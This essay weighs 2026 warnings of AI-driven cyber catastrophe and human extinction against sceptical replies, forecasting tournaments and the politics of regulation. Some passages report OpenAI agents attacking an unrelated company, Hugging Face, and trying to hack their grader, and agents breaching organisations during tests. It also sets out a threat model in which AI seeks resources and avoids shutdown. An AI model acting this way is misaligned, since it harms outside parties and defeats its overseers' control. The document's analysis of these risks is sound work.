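On 9 October the news site Axios reported that AI companies were holding exercises about "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expected one within six to twelve months. Five days later, Lawson (2026) replied in *The Day After 2* that he had seen this before. The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war. RAND turned it into a method for planning exercises in the 1990s, and in a 1996 study it imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the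 United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

Lawson describes a script that cybersecurity officials wrote and AI companies have borrowed. In it, catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting first. News media then report the exercise as though it were evidence, reasoning that if such serious people are worried, there must be something to worry about. This is a nearly pure case of the authority advantage, since the exercise contains no information about the world beyond what its organisers put into it. Lawson accepts that planning is worthwhile, but he objects that companies use these stories to persuade Congress and that policies made from fear often backfire.

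Some of the October coverage supports him. OpenAI said that its scenarios were "not treated as inevitable", yet Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident and are reportedly preparing for the aftermath* said that insiders thought the only question was when such an incident would happen. It also said that "rogue AI agents" had hit two South Korean banks, but its source, the security company CrowdStrike, described a human attacker who used AI tools, mainly to steal customers' data, and then used Anthropic's Claude Code to look for buyers.

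The best reply to Lawson is that testers have now measured the kind of abilities that the old exercises made up for the attacker. RAND's players in the 1990s assumed that Iran could do what the scenario required. In 2026 AISI could report how many of 32 steps a model completed, and engineers could examine the flaws Mythos had found. The earlier predictions may have failed partly because skilled hackers were scarce. If AI ends that scarcity, thirty years without a catastrophe are a poorer guide to the next few years.

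I think Lawson's argument partly holds despite this reply, because lack of skill was never the only obstacle to a catastrophic attack. Russia and the United States have had excellent hackers for decades, and neither has used them to cause anything like the catastrophe in the scenarios, partly because they feared retaliation and partly because victims repair their systems. AI does not obviously change either of those obstacles. It makes the most difference to people who already want to attack but lack the skill, mainly criminals.

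The companies also have a political motive for their warnings, which complicates the idea that they are simply selling fear. According to Digital Trends, executives doubt that serious regulation can pass now, but want influence over whatever Congress considers after a disaster, when proposals could include a halt to advanced AI development. A disaster would be terrible for the companies, but they would benefit from having warned about it and from already being known to Congress.

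### Six months on

By the middle of October 2026, the attack that companies feared had not happened. Axios's example of harm already done was the theft from the South Korean banks. GPT-5.5 had been on general sale for months without causing a catastrophe, though it was weaker at exploits than the released version of Mythos. Anthropic had added about 150 organisations to its project in June, and on 6 October it opened its strongest models, with fewer safeguards, to security professionals who qualify.

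A quiet six months doesn't prove that the April warning was inflated, because partners were repairing thousands of flaws during that time and may have prevented some attacks. The inspections in Iraq made the evidence hard to interpret in the same way. However, nobody has estimated how many of those flaws attackers would have found.

| Claim | State in October 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds serious flaws in well-tested software | Confirmed | Maintainers fixed flaws that it found |
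| It was a leap in turning flaws into attacks | Confirmed | About seven months ahead of trend, by Epoch AI's index |
| It can take over a small, undefended network from inside | Confirmed | AISI's simulations |
| Agents may attack real organisations without instructions | Confirmed | Breaches during tests in mid-2026 |
| AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2023-24 | Overstated | MIT Sloan withdrew the paper |
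| With such a tool, any criminal could hack any major infrastructure | Overstated | No test included a well-defended system |
| Small, cheap models do the same work as Mythos | Overstated | Testers showed them where to look |
| Mythos was an ordinary step forward | Overstated for exploits | Epoch AI's index again |
| It finds far more flaws than older models for the same money | Open | Nobody has published the comparison |
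| It can defeat a well-defended network | Open | AISI is still building such tests |
| An AI-driven catastrophe will come within a year | Open | The forecast runs to October 2027 |

Some alarmed claims and some sceptical ones were overstated. The sceptics who erred did so in the same way as Thomas Friedman, by applying a result from a simplified test to the whole world. Most of the corrections came within about two months of the announcement, from a government institute, a research group and volunteer programmers, none of whom needed Anthropic's claims to be true or false.

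The last forecast in the table will be the hardest to judge, because "a major event" could mean two hours without cash machines or two weeks without water, and the insiders who spoke to Axios have not said which would count.

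## Warnings that AI could cause human extinction, 2023-2026

Human extinction is much easier to define than "a major event", but nobody would survive to confirm that a warning had been correct. People therefore have to argue about the danger in advance, using theory, opinion surveys and the behaviour of AI systems that are far too weak to kill everyone. The warnings also vary greatly in strength.

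### From one sentence to a resignation

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement includes no probability, date or mechanism, so people who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign it alongside people who thought extinction likely.

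That autumn, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Respondents asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Others, asked how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. An outcome can't be more likely to result from one cause than from all causes combined, so many of the answers were probably rough impressions.

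The claim reached a far larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as writing that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right that they believe this. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

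Both men said that current models could not cause extinction. They were worried about a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons, neither of them a forecast of extinction. AI had begun to speed up the building of new AI, and that July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. The same essay contained his warning about agents seizing the internet, which he feared might be possible within 6 to 12 months.

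President Trump pushed back on three successive days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He called the extinction fears a "hoax", according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

| Who | Claim | Probability | Deadline |
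|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, May 2023 | The extinction risk deserves global priority | None given | None |
| Surveyed researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power | 5% (median) | None |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI "could kill us all" | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | About 2036 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents could take over the internet | None given | By September 2027 |
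| Trump, September 2026 | The extinction fears are a hoax | None given | None |

Of the claims from September 2026, only Hubinger's gives both a probability and a date. When Coxon said "could", he was reasoning about the worst case, although he was also partly reporting what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger confirmed that part. Trump dismissed the danger without offering evidence. If the risk is even 1 per cent, calling it a "hoax" is at least as inaccurate as any alarmed statement in the table.

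### The argument in six steps

The usual argument for the danger goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about machines that design better machines, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has roughly six premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems much better than people at nearly all mental work, including AI research.
2. These systems will pursue goals over long periods, because customers will pay more for a system that can.
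3. Developers will fail to give them the intended goals. Training rewards behaviour that looks good, and a system can learn to look good for reasons nobody intended.
4. Whatever its goal, such a system will do better with more resources and without anyone able to switch it off, so it will tend to seek both.
5. People will not be able to stop it.
6. The result will be that everyone dies, and not some lesser disaster.

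The conclusion requires all six premises, so moderate disagreement about each one produces very large disagreement about the probability of extinction. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 26 per cent chance of extinction, while someone who gives each 40 per cent gets 0.4 per cent.

Some premises also have more evidence than others. The Hugging Face attack supports the third, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it, and gives some support to the fourth. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. But people found and contained the agents, and nobody was hurt, so the incident provides little evidence about the fifth premise and none about the sixth.

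### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so the risk cannot be estimated from past cases, as insurers estimate the risk of house fires. Nor does anyone have a theory of AI comparable to the physics astronomers use to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement. Even good forecasters have earned their records mostly on questions about the next year or two, and it would take thousands of questions to find out whether someone who says "1 per cent" should have said "0.01 per cent".

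I find this convincing about the numbers, but it counts equally against anyone who calls the risk negligible. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests reporting two figures when uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. Suppose one side of a die has a star and three other sides might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. An analyst could report AI risk with a low figure for what the evidence establishes and a higher one for what it doesn't rule out, so that policy makers could at least see how wide the gap is.

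Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fifth premise in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They think that an intelligent system has only as much power as people give it, and that businesses and governments will take decades to hand over important work. They would rely on ordinary controls such as audits, access limits and monitoring. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for this view because nobody had given the agents permission to do what they did, although the ordinary controls eventually worked.

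In his 2024 paper "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", the philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on AI self-improvement. He argues that decades of accelerating growth in machine intelligence would be so unusual that the claim needs strong evidence, and he finds the published arguments thin. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and its slowest steps limit its overall speed. If AI made nine-tenths of research a hundred times faster but laboratory experiments, the remaining tenth, took as long as before, research overall would be about nine times faster. A supporter of the warning could fairly reply that a ninefold increase is still frightening.

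El Louadi (2025) went further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writing that sixty years after Good, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or misalignment that resists correction, and that readers should therefore become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. This form of reasoning is sound, because failing to observe something can be evidence against it, as Team B's missing submarine detector showed. But those worried about extinction expect self-improvement to begin when AI systems become good at AI research, so its absence in 1985 or 2015 is hardly evidence against their view.

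El Louadi's flat statement that every major recent advance had come from human researchers would also be harder to defend now. Less than a year after El Louadi wrote this, Amodei wrote that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei has a stake in the matter, and he meant that AI was helping people build AI faster, which falls well short of the autonomous process El Louadi was looking for.

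Gary Marcus accepts that AI could do great harm but doubts the sixth premise. People live on every continent, differ genetically and are resourceful, so killing all of them is much harder than killing very many. The warning's supporters answer that a system far more intelligent than people might find a method nobody has thought of. That may be true, but it can't be tested, and someone could use the same argument to claim that the system would find a way to leave us alone.

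### Money on every side

Anthropic's chief executive published an essay asking the industry to slow down while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions ranging from calling the essay a marketing ploy before the share sale to thinking it did not go nearly far enough. The previous section discussed safety warnings as advertising, but this one did not promote the industry well at first. CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that share prices slipped the following Monday on the prospect of slower building.

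An AI company probably benefits from moderate alarm. Nobody would need an especially careful developer if AI were harmless, and nobody should develop it if it were certain to kill everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi similarly argues that Amodei has to believe good management can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei could still be right, but readers should expect him to take roughly this position whatever the evidence.

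Critics have made somewhat conflicting claims about whether these warnings help AI companies avoid regulation or get it. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* said that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation. This is called regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to hurt smaller rivals. Vice President Vance made a similar point in September 2026, telling reporters that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a Trojan horse", as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports.

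The text of a proposed law is better evidence of regulatory capture than its proponents' tone. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed law would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and that also pass a financial threshold, such as generating over $500 million from AI. Start-ups would be exempt, whereas regulatory capture usually burdens small entrants. But the law would bind large rivals trying to catch up with Anthropic, and slowing the race helps whoever is leading. In China, the *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. That criticism has some basis, because Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China while the West slows down.

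The people who fund safety research have interests too. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, has paid for much of the work on extinction risk and also led Anthropic's first large investment round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, invested in the same round. Their grants look wiser if the public believes the warnings, and their shares gain value if Anthropic prospers. Critics who study surveillance or job losses also have an interest, since they compete with researchers on extinction risk for grants and newspaper space.

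Employees who give up money to issue a warning are the hardest to accuse of self-interest. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone seeking maximum effect would have left out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI expecting to lose most of his family's wealth because he refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Sacrifices like these are good evidence that the speakers mean what they say, but much weaker evidence that the danger is real. For example, Daniel Ellsberg turned down a pension at RAND because he believed in a missile gap that did not exist.

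### Did the alarm speed things up?

In 2025 Marcus replied to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI might kill everyone within about ten years. Marcus argued that such stories help AI companies raise money by persuading investors that enormously powerful systems are near. On this account, people who wanted to slow AI down had helped companies fund work that would speed it up.

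The companies' early history supports him. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone. DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through a conference that his institute ran. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate work on human-level AI.

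Marcus's claim is weaker for recent years. By 2025 the companies had products with hundreds of millions of users, and investors hardly needed warnings of doomsday to see that such products could make money. The warnings probably mattered most when the field was small and a few rich people decided what happened in it.

### What governments did

Because limits on advanced AI would fall mainly on a few strong companies, Benjamin Friedman's theory predicts that governments will do less than the danger justifies.

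In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of AI models costing over $100 million to prepare safety plans, be able to shut the models down and face lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic earned in twenty minutes at its April 2026 revenue rate. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, after its governor negotiated a weaker version.

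The industry's political spending followed the same incentives. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

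Two events fit less neatly with Friedman's theory, under which those who bear the cost of regulation should resist it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years, although much of the industry wanted the provision. In September 2026 several of the companies that would bear the cost of regulation asked for it, and the president refused. A company that slows down alone loses customers, while a rule that slows everyone costs each company much less, so the heads of leading companies may sensibly ask for limits they would never adopt alone. Altman said they would need the government's help with international coordination. Chip makers and data-centre builders, who would also lose money in a slowdown, did not join the appeal.

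By November, Amodei was proposing a law that would require audits, place evaluators permanently inside companies and limit how far AI may take over its own development (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still rejected a pause, arguing that it was infeasible and would let authoritarian states get ahead. By then, the White House had obtained a voluntary industry accord that recommended some similar steps.

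Friedman's theory predicts weak laws when a danger is real and opponents are organised. Legislators would also pass weak laws if they looked at the evidence and found it poor. The record fits the theory, but nobody can call it an under-reaction without first deciding how large the danger is.

### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and others were superforecasters. They made forecasts alone, then argued in mixed teams. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Forecasts for distant dates such as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers.

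Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were meant to converge on good estimates, but in most categories did not. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and the movement funds much work on extinction risk. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The question included any collapse so severe that humanity never recovers.

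| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group (median) | 25% | 20% |

Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4. They thought this response had reduced the danger.

The groups started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that big changes usually come slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group thought of the large animals that died out when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the result. Lack of effort by the sceptics doesn't explain it either, since their median member put in 80 hours, against 31 for the worried group.

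Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including a huge fall in population or lasting misery, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reach a similar result by another method. They used language models to split the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast into separate premises. Guests who disagreed about extinction rarely disagreed about present facts, and mostly agreed that extinction would be bad. They differed over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, expects defences to improve along with attacks, as spam filters did. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says there would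 be no second chance after a failure. The finding is encouraging in one way, because events can eventually settle disagreements about forecasts but not about values, though podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts.

### How the forecasters scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, all of which had answers by mid-2025. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

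Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models beat expectations on three well-known tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated them most. The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but it did so in July 2025.

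This gives the worried side a modest advantage, because the group that gave extinction a higher probability was also less wrong about the speed of AI. However, the resolved questions are relevant to the first of the six premises and hardly at all to the others. A forecaster could be wrong by ten years about AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that people would keep control.

In the spring of 2026, the institute asked another panel when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Among those who expected it this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The two groups no longer seem far apart on timing, at least by this definition. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its experts are still underestimating progress.

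### Crowding out present harms

The *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" assumed that attention is limited and that warnings about extinction were diverting it from present risks.

In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI destroying humanity, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The doomsday headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, false information or lost jobs. Every group remained more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe.

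These results count against the claim that extinction stories distract the public. They don't settle whether the stories distract governments, because passing laws on two problems is harder than worrying about both. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people saw one set of headlines, so they don't show the effect of three years of such coverage.

### A lower bar for a bigger danger

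The philosopher Huw Price used the *Nature* editorial as an example of a common mistake. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts require strong proof and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse.

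A precaution that costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L is worth paying for if the probability of the loss is greater than C divided by L. For example, spending $100 billion to prevent a loss of $10 trillion is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 1 per cent. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the same spending would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.01 per cent.

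Price therefore thinks that people who raise the alarm about AI need only show that it might be right, while people who dismiss it need to be almost certain. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could make a seal fail, but officials overruled them and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers thought the actual risk was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about 1 in 10 million, the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

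The obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify any alarm if someone describes a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him an enormous reward. However little the man believes the promise, the stranger can raise the amount until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. He is right, even on the sceptics' own figures. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.4 per cent is about 40,000 times his aviation standard. In the 2023 collaboration, some sceptics said that a 1 per cent risk was high, and many found even their own estimates worrying. But his reply depends on the experts' estimates being meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

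Precautions aren't certain to work, and they can be dangerous themselves. After 11 September 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Cheney said that the government should respond to a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Reasoning of that kind helped to take the United States into Iraq. Amodei uses the same form of argument against a pause, since he fears what would happen if an authoritarian state got powerful AI first. When either choice could lead to disaster, a rule of acting on small chances doesn't help anyone choose, and people still have to compare probabilities.

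Price's argument establishes that a small chance of extinction is worth money, research and attention, but it doesn't justify describing a small chance as a large one. A scientist can satisfy both Price and Kaufmann by putting the chance at perhaps 1 per cent and explaining why that is too high.

### Evidence short of the end

If everyone is still alive after Hubinger's ten years, that will not show he was wrong, because he gave the world a good chance of surviving. Suppose a reader thinks his estimate, taken as 10 per cent, and one of 0.4 per cent are equally likely to be right. After ten safe years, the reader should still give Hubinger's figure a 47 per cent chance of being the better one. Coxon's claim that extinction "could" happen is even harder to disprove. The sceptics' estimate is also hard to disprove, since only extinction would show that 0.4 per cent was too low, and even then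 it might have been bad luck.

Readers therefore have to look for predictions that can be checked sooner and on which the two sides differ. The 2023 collaboration searched for these and found fewer than its organisers had hoped. One of the best questions was whether METR would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups on average. The wording is also open to dispute, because an AI that rents computers from several companies under false names might count as avoiding shutdown, while breaking into guarded data centres would be a far harder test.

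People have since made claims that outsiders could check sooner:

- Amodei's six to twelve months run out in September 2027. By then testers should be able to say whether a group of agents can spread through a realistic copy of the internet and resist removal.
- Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He would need to say what "out of control" means before then.
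- If self-improvement is under way, research should keep getting faster as people do less of it. If Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, it should level off.
- If alignment is as hard as the worried side thinks, more capable models should take forbidden actions more often in the same tests, or hide them better. El Louadi wrote that serious failures were falling by orders of magnitude each year, which would be strong evidence for the sceptics if independent testers found it.

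None of these would settle the question alone, but if several supported the same conclusion, a reasonable person should revise an estimate of 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent somewhat.

Both groups in the collaboration also found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes sides has probably learned something new. But it also means that people in each group are partly waiting for their peers to change their minds first.
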